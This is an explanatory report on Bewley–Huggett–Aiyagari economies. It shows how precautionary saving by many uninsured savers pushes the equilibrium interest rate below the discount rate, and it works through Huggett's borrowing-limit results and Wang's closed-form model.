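# Falling returns when many precautionary savers compete: Bewley–Huggett–Aiyagari economies

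## What the models contain and the question they answer

A Bewley–Huggett–Aiyagari economy is a mathematical model of many people who save because their incomes fluctuate and they cannot buy insurance against the fluctuations. Economists use such models, named after Truman Bewley, Mark Huggett and S. Rao Aiyagari, to study interest rates, wealth inequality and the effects of government policy. The most important result for this report is that the return on saving settles in the long run below the rate at which the savers discount the future.

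Suppose a bank pays 5% a year forever, and a depositor with an uncertain income discounts the future at 4% a year. The bank pays more than the depositor needs as compensation for waiting, and a bigger balance also protects against bad years, so no balance is large enough that the depositor would choose to stop saving. One person can do this without trouble, but borrowers or firms have to earn the 5% that savers receive. If everybody saves this way, either there are too many lenders and too few borrowers, or firms end up with more machines than they can run at a 5% profit, and the rate falls. The question is how far it has to fall before total wealth stops growing.

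These models let economists calculate how much returns fall when a whole population of agents accumulates resources. Some people argue that capable agents, including artificial ones, will gather resources without limit because resources help with almost any goal. That argument omits the fall in returns if it is based on a single agent with fixed returns.

### Where the models come from

Bewley (1977) studied a consumer who saves against a fluctuating income, and QuantEcon's lecture *The Aiyagari Model* traces the whole class of models to that work. In 1986 Bewley put a continuum of such consumers, whose incomes fluctuate independently, into one economy with money. Ayşe İmrohoroğlu (1989) modeled the fluctuations as spells of work and unemployment to measure the cost of business cycles to people who cannot borrow freely. Huggett (1990), in *The Risk-Free Rate in Heterogeneous-Agent, Incomplete-Insurance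 Economies*, used her interpretation of income risk and asked why safe debt had paid an average real return of less than 1% a year. The journal version appeared in 1993. Aiyagari (1993), in *Uninsured Idiosyncratic Risk and Aggregate Saving*, put the same kind of savers into the standard growth model, where their savings become productive capital. The paper appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 1994. Economists have not settled on a name for these models. *Recent Advances on Uniqueness of Competitive Equilibrium* (2024) gives "Bewley-İmrohoroğlu-Huggett-Aiyagari" or "some permutation of a subset of these names", while others write "the standard incomplete markets model".

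### The saver's problem

The population is a continuum, which means that there are so many savers that each is a negligible part of the whole. Each saver's income moves up and down at random, independently of everybody else's. Economists call this idiosyncratic risk. It averages out: some people lose their jobs every year, but the share who do so is always the same, and total income stays constant. So there are no recessions in these economies, and no booms. (The law of large numbers is a delicate matter for a continuum of independent people. Höfer (2025), in *Stationary Heterogeneous-Agent Models in Continuous Time*, points to the technical conditions under which it holds.)

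The continuum also justifies price-taking. Each saver is too small to affect the interest rate and so takes it as given. Their combined saving does change the rate, but this gives no individual a reason to save less.

There is a single asset, and it pays the same next year whatever happens to its owner. That makes the income risk uninsurable. A saver can build up a reserve, but cannot buy a contract that pays out only on losing a job. In each period the saver faces the budget constraint

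c + a′ = y + Ra, with a′ ≥ −b.

The right-hand side is what the saver has, which is this period's income y plus last period's assets a with interest, where r is the interest rate and R = 1 + r. The left-hand side is how the saver uses it, consuming an amount c and carrying assets a′ into the next period. Negative assets are debt, and the borrowing limit b is the largest debt a saver may hold. It is often zero. *Notes on Aiyagari (1994)* also caps b at the lowest possible labour income divided by r, because a saver who earned that income forever would need all of it to pay the interest on a debt of that size. If the lowest possible income is 10,000 a year and the interest rate is 4%, the cap is 250,000.

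Savers choose consumption c to maximise the expected discounted sum of utility u(c) over all future periods, with utility t periods ahead weighted by β^t, where β is the discount factor. The discount rate ρ = 1/β − 1 expresses this impatience in the form of an interest rate, so β = 0.96 gives ρ of about 4.2% a year. The usual utility function is u(c) = c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or log c when γ = 1, where γ, relative risk aversion, measures how much savers dislike uneven consumption. In *An Impossibility Theorem for Wealth in Heterogeneous-agent Models with Limited Heterogeneity*, Stachurski and Toda (2019) call a model "canonical" only if savers live forever, have a constant discount factor and earn a riskless return.

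Now consider a saver who is thinking of putting aside one more unit. The cost is the marginal utility of consumption today, u′(c), the value of the last bit consumed. Next period the unit has become R units, and each is worth u′(c′), where c′ is next period's consumption. That consumption is still uncertain, so the saver takes the expectation, E, and discounts it by β. If the expected gain were larger than the cost, the saver would put the unit aside, because it is always possible to consume a little less. At the best choice, then, the gain cannot exceed the cost:

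u′(c) ≥ βR E[u′(c′)].

This is the Euler inequality, which can be strict only for a saver at the borrowing limit. Anyone else who would lose more utility today by saving a little more than they would gain later would save less or borrow more until the two were equal, but a saver at the limit cannot move any more consumption from the future to the present. In Huggett's notation, the asset has price q = 1/R, and the condition is otherwise the same.

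### Why uncertainty raises saving

*Precautionary Saving and Precautionary Wealth* (Carroll and Kimball, 2006) defines precautionary saving as the additional saving that results from knowing that future income is risky. A two-period example shows why it arises. Suppose utility is logarithmic, so u′(c) = 1/c, and set β = R = 1 to remove the effects of impatience and interest. A saver who earns 100 today and is certain to earn 100 tomorrow has no reason to save.

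Suppose that tomorrow's income is instead 150 or 50 with equal odds. The average is still 100. But a saver who puts nothing aside now expects a marginal utility tomorrow of ½(1/150 + 1/50) = 0.0133, against 1/100 = 0.0100 today. An extra unit is worth a third more tomorrow than today. The saver moves units across until the two sides agree,

1/(100 − s) = ½[1/(150 + s) + 1/(50 + s)],

which happens at s = 11.2.

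Average marginal utility rose because marginal utility is convex. It climbs steeply as consumption falls and flattens out as consumption rises, so the bad outcome adds more to the average than the good outcome takes away. Disliking risk would not be enough, because a saver with quadratic utility also dislikes risk but puts nothing aside. Marginal utility is then a straight line, so its average over 150 and 50 equals its value at 100. Economists call the relevant degree of convexity prudence. Carroll and Kimball give relative prudence as γ + 1 when relative risk aversion is a constant γ.

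Two variations on the example matter for what follows. In one, the saver is impatient, with β = 0.9. In the other, the saver is as patient as in the original example but already has 1,000 in the bank.

| Saver | Saving if tomorrow's income is 100 | Saving if it is 150 or 50 | Extra saving due to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient, no assets | 0 | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| Impatient, no assets | −5.3 | 7.0 | 12.3 |
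| Patient, assets of 1,000 | 500 | 502.1 | 2.1 |

An impatient consumer with little wealth would borrow if the future were certain, but saves because it is risky. A rich consumer facing the same risk hardly reacts to it. When βR < 1, precaution outweighs impatience at low wealth but not at high wealth, so wealth drifts towards a level in between, which Carroll and Kimball call a target. They also remark that this result depends less on the exact nature of the income risk than on the assumption of impatience.

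The borrowing limit is a separate reason to save. A saver who can borrow today may hit the limit next year and then have to cut consumption by the full amount of any loss. Keeping a reserve guards against this, even when utility is quadratic and marginal utility is therefore linear.

### The full-insurance benchmark

To measure how uninsurable risk affects the interest rate, economists compare these economies with one in which people can insure against all of it. *Consumption*, a textbook chapter by Violante, models full insurance using Arrow securities, contracts that each pay out in one particular state of the world. If a full set of them is available and everyone has the same γ, each person consumes a fixed share of total consumption. That share depends on the person's initial wealth, not on later luck.

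If total consumption is also constant, then each person's consumption is constant, c′ = c, and nobody is stuck at a borrowing limit. The Euler inequality becomes the equation u′(c) = βR u′(c), so βR = 1, or r = ρ. If r were higher, everybody would want to consume less now and more later, which is impossible when the total is constant. In an economy with capital, people would keep adding to it, lowering its return, until r fell to ρ, so the equality describes the long run. It also assumes no growth. If consumption grew at a rate g, the benchmark would be roughly ρ + γg. For Huggett's parameter values, the benchmark is about 4% a year.

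Real households are only partly insured. Violante reviews tests that regress the growth of a household's consumption on the growth of its own income and of aggregate consumption. A household's own income should have no effect under full insurance, and should be the only influence under autarky, where people consume what they earn. The estimates fall in between. Cochrane (1991) found that American households' spending on food responds to illness and involuntary job loss, though not one for one, and Attanasio and Davis (1996) reported a "spectacular failure" of insurance between groups of workers whose relative earnings had shifted in the 1980s.

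The original papers assume the missing insurance and do not derive it. Violante names two obvious candidates for an explanation, which are that people have private information about their own risks and that contracts are hard to enforce. Because the missing insurance is assumed, no new kind of contract can appear in the model when income risk rises. The assumption may be less arbitrary than it looks, though. Allen (1985) and Cole and Kocherlakota (2001) showed that when nobody can observe anyone else's income or saving, the best arrangement people can sustain amounts to trade in a single bond.

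### Stationary equilibrium

So far the interest rate has been taken as given. To determine it, economists look for a stationary equilibrium, in which prices and the distribution of wealth stay constant while individuals move within that distribution. Huggett's definition has three conditions. Every saver chooses optimally given the price of the asset. Markets clear, which means that holdings add up to zero when the only asset is other people's debt. The distribution of savers over wealth and income stays the same from one period to the next, because others take the places of people who slide down after a run of bad luck.

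The conditions are circular. Prices determine how much each person saves. Those choices and the random incomes determine a long-run distribution of wealth, which determines total wealth and therefore prices. An equilibrium is a fixed point of this process, meaning a distribution that leads back to itself. Höfer writes the process out as an explicit mapping from distributions to distributions.

QuantEcon's method for an economy with capital repeats the same steps. The computer guesses a capital stock, works out the interest rate and wage that firms would pay with that much capital, solves the saver's problem at those prices, and averages the wealth that savers end up holding. With QuantEcon's parameter values, a guess of 8 units of capital per worker implies an interest rate of about 3.2%. If savers who face that rate and the matching wage hold 8 units on average, the search ends. Otherwise,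 the computer tries another guess.

Such a fixed point need not exist, and there may be more than one. *Continuous-Time Heterogeneous Agent Models with Recursive Utility and Preference for Late Resolution* (2026) gives one of the more recent existence proofs, using more general preferences than those above. It shows that Huggett's and Aiyagari's economies each have an equilibrium with an interest rate between zero and ρ if the gap between high and low income is not too wide.

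That the rate must lie below ρ follows almost at once from the Euler inequality, by an argument in *Notes on Aiyagari (1994)*. Write M for the average of u′(c) over the whole population. In a stationary equilibrium the distribution of consumption is the same every period, so M is the same this period and next. Averaging the Euler inequality over everybody then gives

M ≥ βR M.

Some savers have had enough bad luck to be at the borrowing limit. The inequality is strict for them and therefore for the average, so βR < 1, or equivalently r < ρ. If nobody were at the limit, βR would have to equal 1, and savers exposed to risk would never stop accumulating at that rate. Stachurski and Toda make the general point that without βR < 1, each person's consumption eventually grows beyond any bound, which makes it impossible for markets to clear.

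The averaging argument is consistent with a gap between r and ρ of a hundredth of a percentage point or of ten points. The size of the gap depends on how much wealth people want to hold at each interest rate below ρ and on how much of the asset is available.

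## How much wealth savers want at each interest rate

If the interest rate r and the wage stay fixed forever and everyone saves as they like, the distribution of wealth eventually settles down. Average wealth in that distribution is called desired aggregate wealth, A(r). Höfer proves that for any r below ρ, and for the usual utility functions, exactly one such distribution exists and the economy converges to it from any starting point, so A(r) does not depend on who was rich at the start. A(r) also changes continuously with r.

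A saver with a constant and certain income runs wealth down to the borrowing limit if r is below ρ, keeps current wealth unchanged if r equals ρ, and accumulates forever if r is above ρ. Plotted against r, desired wealth is therefore flat at the borrowing limit until r reaches ρ, where it becomes vertical. Income risk turns this step into a curve that rises above the borrowing limit at some rate below ρ and grows without limit as r approaches ρ.

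Most of this section uses one example. Savers have log utility, cannot borrow, and discount the future at ρ = 4% a year. Each earns either 1.2 or 0.8 and switches to the other income at a rate of 5% a year, so average income is 1 and wealth is measured in years of average income. Time is continuous, as in Höfer's model, so the condition βR = 1 becomes r = ρ.

### Where saving starts

Take somebody who earns 1.2, has no wealth and consumes the whole income. A unit put aside earns r, and the saver's impatience costs ρ. But the unit also has some value as insurance. With a 5% yearly rate the saver's income drops to 0.8, and marginal utility, which is 1/c, then rises from 1/1.2 to 1/0.8, or by half. The prospect of that rise is worth

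0.05 × (1.5 − 1) = 2.5% a year

on top of the interest. Saving therefore pays only if r + 2.5% exceeds 4%. Somebody who earns 0.8 has less reason to save, because that income can only go up. So nobody saves once r is 1.5% or less, and A(r) is zero.

Höfer's general formula does the same sum for any list of incomes. Write λ(z, y) for the yearly rate at which people move from income z to income y. With no borrowing and a wage of 1,

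Θ = max over z of Σ λ(z, y) × [u′(y)/u′(z) − 1],

where the sum runs over all other incomes y. Everybody ends up with no wealth if ρ − r ≥ Θ, and some people hold wealth if ρ − r is any smaller. Economists call people in the first situation hand-to-mouth. If borrowing is possible, the formula uses incomes net of the interest on the largest permitted debt, which makes Θ depend on r, and "hand-to-mouth" means that everybody is as deep in debt as the limit allows.

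The threshold is sensitive to risk aversion. With γ = 3 instead of log utility, the fall in income raises marginal utility by a factor of 1.5³ = 3.375, Θ becomes 11.9%, and people stop saving only when r falls to −7.9%. They would still hold an asset that lost 7% of its value every year. The threshold also depends on the size and frequency of the fall. With log utility, if the fall occurs at a rate of 1% a year instead of 5%, Θ is 0.5% and nobody saves at any interest rate up to 3.5%. If falls are very rare, people want no wealth until r is nearly ρ.

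### Why each saver's wealth has a ceiling

Above the threshold, people with the high income start to save. If r is below ρ, they stop at some level of wealth, which we can estimate roughly with the same comparison that gave the threshold.

Suppose a saver with wealth a and income 1.2 is still adding to it. This saver consumes at most ra + 1.2, which is interest plus earnings. After a fall in income the saver would draw on wealth and so consume more than ra + 0.8. (Höfer shows that people with the lowest income always run their wealth down.) Marginal utility would therefore rise by a factor of less than (ra + 1.2)/(ra + 0.8), and the insurance value of another unit is below

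0.05 × 0.4/(ra + 0.8).

This shrinks as a grows, because the same loss of 0.4 makes less difference to somebody with a large income from interest. Impatience does not shrink. Once the insurance value is below ρ − r the saver has no reason to add more. Solving for a gives a ceiling of [0.02/(ρ − r) − 0.8]/r, with these values when ρ = 4%:

| Interest rate r | Nobody adds to wealth above (years of average income) |
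|---|---|
| 1.5% | 0 |
| 2% | 10 |
| 3% | 40 |
| 3.5% | 91 |
| 3.9% | 492 |
| 3.99% | 4,992 |

These figures are upper limits on what any individual accumulates. A(r) is lower because at any time half the population has the low income and is spending its savings. The limit reaches zero at 1.5%, the interest rate at which saving stops. Near 4%, changing the interest rate by a tenth of a percentage point makes a very large difference to the limit.

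The argument works only if the gap between marginal utility in good and bad times closes as people get richer. Höfer requires that, for any two incomes y and z, the ratio u′(c + y)/u′(c + z) not stay above 1 as consumption c goes to infinity. This holds if absolute risk aversion, −u″(c)/u′(c), falls to zero. With constant relative risk aversion γ, absolute risk aversion is γ/c, so the condition holds for every γ. Açıkgöz (2016), in *On the Existence and Uniqueness of Stationary Equilibrium in Bewley Economies*, derives a ceiling under a similar condition for any finite set of incomes, however people move between them.

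Exponential utility, −e^(−θc), fails the condition because its absolute risk aversion is θ at every level of consumption. A rich saver is therefore as averse to risking a loss of 0.4 as a poor one. Höfer remarks, without proof, that when the condition fails, wealth can grow to infinity even though r is below ρ. Schechtman and Escudero constructed an example in 1977.

Let θ = 5, r = 3% and ρ = 3.4%, with the incomes as before. Far from the borrowing limit, this saver adds on average about 0.8% of a year's average income to wealth every year, whether wealth is 100 or 10,000. A saver with constant relative risk aversion of γ = 5 is equally averse to risk when consumption is 1, but never adds to wealth once it exceeds 833. So impatience alone does not keep wealth finite. Savers must also care less about a given loss as they get richer, which is a plausible assumption about tastes but does not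 follow from rational choice.

### What happens when r equals ρ

At r = ρ, interest exactly offsets the saver's impatience, and the formula for the ceiling is undefined because its denominator is zero. The saver's behavior then depends on whether income is predictable.

Suppose first that income is predictable. A person knows that she will earn 1.2 and 0.8 in alternate years, and starts in a good year with no wealth, at an interest rate of 4%. Her best plan is to consume 1.004 every year, saving 0.196 in each good year and spending it with interest in the next. Her wealth never exceeds a fifth of a year's income. More generally, Chamberlain and Wilson (2000) prove in *Optimal Intertemporal Consumption under Uncertainty* that with certain income and βR = 1, consumption never falls and normally settles at a finite level that future income can support.

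Then they make income uncertain, and wealth goes to infinity with probability one.

Their proof starts from the Euler inequality. When βR = 1 it reads

u′(c) ≥ E[u′(c′)],

so marginal utility next period is, on average, no higher than it is now. A random sequence with this property is a supermartingale. Marginal utility also cannot be negative, and a theorem of the mathematician Joseph Doob says that a non-negative supermartingale converges to a finite limit with probability one. To see why, suppose that marginal utility kept moving from below 0.5 to above 1 and back. A gambler could buy at 0.5 and sell at 1, over and over, and would never have more than 0.5 at stake in any round because the price cannot fall below zero. That would be a way to make unlimited money from an asset that on average does not appreciate. So the swings have to die out.

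If marginal utility converges, consumption converges to a finite level or to infinity. Suppose it settles near a finite level c. Income keeps fluctuating, so a saver who keeps consumption nearly constant must absorb the fluctuations in wealth. For wealth to stay within bounds, the discounted value of all future income would have to equal the discounted cost of consuming c forever, minus current wealth. The saver knows that cost and current wealth today but not future income, and any mismatch compounds. At 4% interest, a shortfall of 1 this year grows to 7.1 after fifty years.

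If consumption stayed near a constant level c, wealth would, with some probability, rise or fall without bound. The borrowing limit prevents wealth from falling without bound, and Chamberlain and Wilson show that if wealth rises without bound, consumption must too. Consumption therefore cannot stay near c. The only remaining possibility is that marginal utility converges to zero, which means that consumption and wealth grow without bound.

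The second half of the proof requires that, at every date and after any history, discounted future income has at least a fixed minimum probability of falling outside any sufficiently narrow range. If income has an upper bound, it is enough that the variance of discounted future income, given what the saver knows, never drops below some positive number. The two-income example satisfies this because someone who has just got the high income may lose it at any time. If the risk fades over time, consumption can have a finite limit.

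When r is above ρ, anyone with a positive income at some date ends up with unbounded consumption, even without uncertainty. The supermartingale (βR)^t u′(c) converges, and since (βR)^t grows without limit, u′(c) must go to zero.

Chamberlain and Wilson assumed bounded utility. Ma, Stachurski and Toda (2020), in *The Income Fluctuation Problem and the Evolution of Wealth*, point out that this rules out many standard settings, including constant relative risk aversion. They drop the assumption and, when returns are random, replace the requirement βR < 1 with a condition on the long-run growth of discounted returns. Log utility is unbounded, so later proofs are needed to establish how the log savers in the example behave near ρ.

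### Approaching ρ from below

The claim that A(r) goes to infinity as r rises to ρ needs its own proof. Economists used to infer it from Chamberlain and Wilson's theorem, reasoning that wealth is infinite at ρ and that the distribution of wealth changes continuously with r. Açıkgöz objects that no stationary distribution exists at ρ, so the distribution cannot be continuous there. The usual continuity theorem also requires a single upper bound on wealth for all the interest rates considered, and the table above shows that the bound goes to infinity as r approaches ρ.

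Höfer's direct proof quantifies the earlier averaging argument that r is below ρ. In a stationary distribution, average marginal utility across the population is constant, so expected rises and falls must cancel. A saver away from the borrowing limit expects marginal utility to rise at the rate ρ − r, because an impatient saver plans to consume less later. A saver at the limit with the lowest income expects it to fall, because income can only improve. When r is very close to ρ, the rises are tiny, so very few people can be at the limit with the lowest income. Their share of the population is at most a constant times ρ − r.

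Now pick any level of wealth L, such as 100 years' income. A long enough spell at the low income takes everybody below L down to the limit, and there is some minimum probability p of such a spell within a fixed time T, the same p for every r up to ρ. If many savers had less than L, a fraction p of them would be at the limit T years later. Since few people are at the limit, few can have less than L:

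share of savers with wealth up to L ≤ C × (ρ − r),

where C depends on L but not on r. Everybody else has more than L, so A(r) is at least L times their share. As r rises to ρ that share goes to one, and A(r) eventually exceeds any number below L. But L could have been anything. If C happened to be 50 for L = 100, a gap of a tenth of a percentage point would leave at most 5% of savers with 100 years' income or less, and average wealth would be at least 95.

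Höfer does not estimate C, so the proof does not say how fast A(r) grows as the gap closes.

Precautionary saving normally comes from prudence (the convexity of marginal utility), but none of these proofs assumes prudence, so it is unclear what drives people to save so much. Chamberlain and Wilson wrote that their argument "does not provide a very convincing economic explanation". They gave the example of a consumer with quadratic utility, a finite horizon and an income that changes by a random percentage every year. This consumer spends each year's income, and more uncertainty about the future makes no difference. The puzzle is why the same consumer would accumulate wealth forever if the horizon were infinite.

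Açıkgöz's answer is the borrowing limit. Let θ now stand for how much a saver at the limit would gain from being allowed slightly more debt, in units of marginal utility, with θ = 0 for everybody else. Applying the Euler condition twice gives

u′(c₀) = (βR)² E[u′(c₂)] + θ₀ + βR E[θ₁],

and applying it T times adds a term for every date up to T. The chance of hitting the limit at any of those dates raises marginal utility today, which means that the saver consumes less now. Over a finite horizon a rich enough person can ignore these terms, because no run of bad luck is long enough to exhaust the money. Over an infinite horizon it always could be, however rich the saver is. When βR = 1, impatience offers nothing to set against this. The explanation is more convincing than the original proof, and it makes clear that a saver needs only a dislike of uneven consumption, a limit on debt and a risk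 that does not go away.

The result also holds under quite different preferences. *Continuous-Time Heterogeneous Agent Models with Recursive Utility and Preference for Late Resolution* separates the dislike of risk from the dislike of consumption that varies over time, and again finds that no stationary distribution exists at r = ρ and that total wealth grows without bound as r approaches ρ. Ma, Stachurski and Wu (2026), in *Risk Sensitivity and Stationary Equilibrium in Incomplete Markets*, extend the divergence result to savers who put extra weight on bad outcomes.

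The result that wealth grows without bound at βR = 1 is less robust to changes that let people escape the risk. Zhu (2020) lets savers choose how much to work and finds that at βR = 1 wealth either goes to infinity or converges to a finite level. Chamberlain and Wilson's condition on income helps explain the finite case. Açıkgöz notes that in a related model by Marcet, Obiols-Homs and Weil, people who become rich enough stop working, which removes their earnings risk. Death has a similar effect. In a model by Kuhn where savers face a constant probability of dying, a stationary distribution exists even at r = ρ, since few people live long enough to accumulate a great fortune.

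### What a point on the curve means

Desired wealth is therefore zero, or at the borrowing limit, for r up to the hand-to-mouth threshold, and it grows without bound as r approaches ρ. Höfer proves that it rises with r throughout the range in between if γ is at most 1 and borrowing is impossible, but for higher γ it can fall over part of that range. Under constant relative risk aversion and no borrowing, desired wealth at each interest rate is also proportional to the wage.

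A(r) is the average wealth people would want to hold if they faced the same r for as long as it takes their wealth to settle down. In the example, that could take generations, because the average spell at one income lasts twenty years. A(r) also doesn't depend on how much wealth exists. As r approaches 4%, average desired wealth passes 100 and then 1,000 years' income, even if the economy contains nothing to own.

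If savers want to hold more wealth at an interest rate of 3.9% than is available, the rate must fall. How far it falls depends on the supply of assets. In the simplest case, the only asset is other savers' debt.

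## When assets cannot grow: the interest rate in Huggett's exchange economy

In Huggett's economy, people receive their income as a perishable good, and the only asset they can own is a claim on somebody else's future income. Every loan is an asset to the lender and a debt to the borrower, so total net wealth is zero at every interest rate. One saver can become richer only if others go further into debt. When people together want to hold more than zero net wealth, the interest rate falls until the total they want to hold is zero.

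### Huggett's numbers

One period lasts two months. People receive 1 unit of the good per period when employed and 0.1 when unemployed. Each period, 7.5% of the employed lose their jobs and half of the unemployed find one, so about 13% of people are unemployed at any time.

Huggett chose these values to match American data. They make the standard deviation of a person's annual earnings 20% of the average, which is within the range of 16% to 32% by which prime-age men's hours of work varied in the 1970s, depending on education. A spell without work in the model lasts 17 weeks on average, longer than the 12.3 weeks in the official unemployment statistics for men. Huggett defended the longer figure by noting that about a quarter of men's unemployment spells in 1974 ended when the man stopped looking for work, not when he found a job.

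Savers have a discount factor of 0.96 a year and relative risk aversion γ of 1.5. Average income is 5.3 units a year, and the borrowing limit is 2, 4, 6 or 8 units. The computer finds the equilibrium by the trial and error described earlier, this time varying the price q of a claim to one unit next period. If savers' balances add up to more than zero, it tries a higher q, which means a lower interest rate.

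Edmond's *Introduction to incomplete markets* reproduces the interest rates Huggett published in 1993. The table lists them beside the rates from Huggett's 1990 working paper, with the limits converted into months of average income.

| Borrowing limit | Annual rate, γ = 1.5 (1993) | Annual rate, γ = 1.5 (1990) | Annual rate, γ = 3 (1990) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months' income | −7.1% | −7.4% | −23% |
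| 9 months | 2.3% | 1.2% | −4.5% |
| 14 months | 3.4% | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| 18 months | 4.0% | 3.5% | 2.4% |
| Full-insurance benchmark | 4.2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |

In the 1993 figures, the interest rate is 11 percentage points below the benchmark at the tightest borrowing limit and 0.2 points below it at the loosest. The rate at the tightest limit is −7.1%, so somebody who lends 100 gets back about 93 a year later. Lenders accept this because the good perishes. If they could store it without loss, nobody would lend at a negative rate, and total wealth could be positive because it would include the stored goods.

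The two columns for γ = 1.5 differ by about a percentage point at the nine-month limit. They use the same parameter values, so the difference is probably numerical. Huggett warned in 1990 that the size of the computational error was unknown, and found that the computed demand for loans depended somewhat on the spacing of the wealth grid. Kirkby (2022), in *Quantitative Macroeconomics*, recomputed the 1993 article's tables with new code and much finer grids. Half of the entries differ from the originals by less than 1.5%, and a quarter differ by more than 13.4%. The 13.4% figure is probably the better guide to the interest rates, because the tables also list bond prices, which are all close to 1 and could hardly change much. An error of 13.4% in a rate of 2.3% is 0.3 of a percentage point, which is too small to change the pattern.

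### Why tighter credit lowers the rate

A person's reserve is what they own plus what they could still borrow. Balances average zero across the population, so if everyone can borrow up to nine months' income, reserves average exactly nine months' income, however much people would like to have.

Each row of the table is therefore close to a point on a curve of desired wealth against the interest rate. People want an average reserve of 4.5 months' income when the rate is −7.1%, nine months' when it is 2.3%, and eighteen months' when it is 4.0%. If lenders cut the borrowing limit from eighteen months' income to 4.5, everybody has a smaller reserve and wants to rebuild it. They cannot all do so, because one person's extra saving has to be another person's extra debt. The rate falls until the average person no longer wants more than 4.5 months' income in reserve.

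Edmond attributes the low interest rate to the large buffer stocks that households acquire to insure themselves. In equilibrium, though, the average buffer stock is smallest where the rate is lowest. The large buffer stocks are the ones households would build up if the rate were higher.

The extreme case is a limit of zero. Nobody can borrow, so nobody can lend, and everybody consumes their income. The interest rate must be low enough that even the person keenest to save does not want to. This is the hand-to-mouth threshold of the previous section, which was 1.5% in the example there. (Any lower rate also clears the market, since there is still no trade.) In Huggett's economy the keenest saver is somebody with a job and a 7.5% chance of losing it, which would multiply marginal utility by 10^1.5, or about 32. This person would pay up to

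0.9932 × (0.925 + 0.075 × 31.6) = 3.27

units today for one unit two months from now, where 0.9932 is the two-month discount factor. The equilibrium return is then a loss of 69% every two months. Krusell, Mukoyama and Smith (2011), in *Asset prices in a Huggett economy*, use the case of the tightest possible limits because it allows them to solve for asset prices with formulas instead of a computer.

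### How much of the low rate this explains

The return below 1% that Huggett set out to explain is hard to reconcile with full insurance, because consumption growth at rate g raises the benchmark by about γg. In Edmond's example, where g = 1.8% and ρ = 4%, the benchmark is about 6% if γ is 1 and 40% if γ is 20. Economists had considered very high risk aversion (a high γ) as an explanation for the large gap between returns on shares and safe debt, but in these models it makes the safe rate far too high.

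In Huggett's economy, greater risk aversion lowers the interest rate. At the fourteen-month limit, doubling γ from 1.5 to 3 lowers the rate from 3.0% to 0.5%. This is partly because the economy does not grow, so the term γg is zero. With growth of 1.8% and γ = 1.5, the benchmark would be nearly 7%, and uninsurable risk would have to lower the rate by about six points instead of three to match the data.

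With γ = 1.5, the rate falls below 1% only if people can borrow less than about nine months' income. Yet a person could in principle repay much more. At an interest rate of 4%, somebody who never worked again could pay the interest on a debt of almost three years' average income. The size of the effect depends heavily on the borrowing limit, which the model takes as given. Huggett concluded that the rate "does not differ dramatically" from the benchmark at every feasible limit, and that it would be nice to have a theory that explained the limit.

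### A version with a formula for the interest rate

Wang (2003), in *Caballero Meets Bewley*, changes the assumptions so that the equilibrium can be solved by hand. Loans are still the only asset, but savers have exponential utility with absolute risk aversion θ. Instead of a borrowing limit, they face a rule that debt may not grow too fast.

Suppose that next year's consumption is c′ = c + m + σε, where m is the expected change, ε is a standard normal shock and σ measures how uncertain consumption is. The Euler condition is

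e^(−θc) = βR E[e^(−θc′)].

The average of e^(−θσε) is e^(θ²σ²/2), so taking logarithms gives

m = log(βR)/θ + θσ²/2 ≈ (r − ρ)/θ + θσ²/2.

The first term is the effect of impatience, which is negative when r is below ρ, and the second is the effect of precaution. With exponential utility, m is the same for rich and poor.

Total income is constant and nobody can store anything, so total consumption is constant too. The average change in consumption must be zero, and since m is the same for everybody, m = 0. Therefore

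r = ρ − θ²σ²/2.

With θ = 3, σ = 0.1 and ρ = 5%, the precautionary term is 3 × 0.01/2 = 1.5% of average income a year. Impatience has to offset it, so (r − 5%)/3 = −1.5% and r = 0.5%. At any higher rate, everybody would plan for rising consumption, which the economy could not supply.

This σ measures the uncertainty of consumption, which equals the uncertainty of income only if changes in income are permanent. In Wang's model, the effect of an income shock fades. If a share φ of it survives from one year to the next, consumption changes by r/(1 + r − φ) for each unit of the shock, because the saver spreads the gain or loss over the future. Suppose that income shocks have a standard deviation of 0.1 but fade by 10% a year, so that φ = 0.9. Consumption then moves by about 31% of each shock, and the formula gives r = 4.6%. The interest rate falls below ρ by less than half a percentage point,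 compared with 4.5 points when shocks of the same size are permanent.

Wang proves that at least one equilibrium exists with r between zero and ρ, and none at or above ρ. Toda (2017) shows in *Huggett economies with multiple stationary equilibria* that the equilibrium is unique when income follows the simple process just described. In that case, a higher rate weakens the effect of impatience and makes consumption respond more to shocks, and both increase saving. Toda also finds income processes with at least three equilibria. This could happen, for instance, if a rise in income now tends to precede a long period of slightly lower income. At a low interest rate, the later losses outweigh the initial gain, but at a higher rate the two nearly cancel. Consumption is then less risky, so precautionary saving can fall as r rises.

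### Individual fortunes when the total is fixed

Total wealth in Wang's economy is always zero, but individual wealth doesn't settle around any level. Regardless of their current wealth, people with above-average income add a fixed share of the excess to their wealth, and people with below-average income reduce their wealth by the same share of the shortfall. With φ = 0.9, the share is 69%. If everybody starts with no wealth, the standard deviation of wealth after a century is about 6.5 years' average income. It roughly doubles each time the elapsed time quadruples, as some people become richer and others go deeper into debt to them.

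Wang's interest rate is constant while the distribution of wealth keeps spreading, so this is not a stationary equilibrium in the sense used so far. This is also why r can be below ρ even though nobody is at a borrowing limit. The earlier averaging argument relied on average marginal utility staying constant, but here it rises every year because people deep in debt consume very little and have very high marginal utility. Exponential utility even allows consumption to be negative, so the model is more useful for calculating interest rates than for describing what happens to the poorest. Wang notes that one way to keep wealth from spreading forever is to let people die with some probability each year.

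In Huggett's economy, by contrast, everybody's wealth stays between the borrowing limit and a ceiling of the kind derived in the previous section. Kam and Lee, in *On Stationary Recursive Equilibria and Non-Degenerate State Spaces*, close a gap in Huggett's argument by ruling out an equilibrium in which everybody is stuck at the limit forever. In that case everybody would be a borrower, and the loan market could not clear without lenders.

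### Government debt as an outside asset

Savers as a group can hold positive wealth if someone outside the group owes them something. Economists call such a claim an outside asset, and government debt is the usual example. If the government owes B per person in real terms, the market clears when A(r) = B instead of A(r) = 0.

Issuing debt has the same effect as loosening the borrowing limit. Krusell and colleagues show in *Technical Appendix to "Asset Prices in a Huggett Economy"* that an economy with assets in positive supply is equivalent to one with assets in zero supply and looser limits. Suppose that nobody can borrow privately and that the government pays the interest on its debt with an equal tax on everybody. Each person owns some bonds and owes a share B of the public debt through future taxes. Subtracting this share from the person's bonds gives a net position that can be as low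 as −B and averages zero across people, as in Huggett's economy with a borrowing limit of B.

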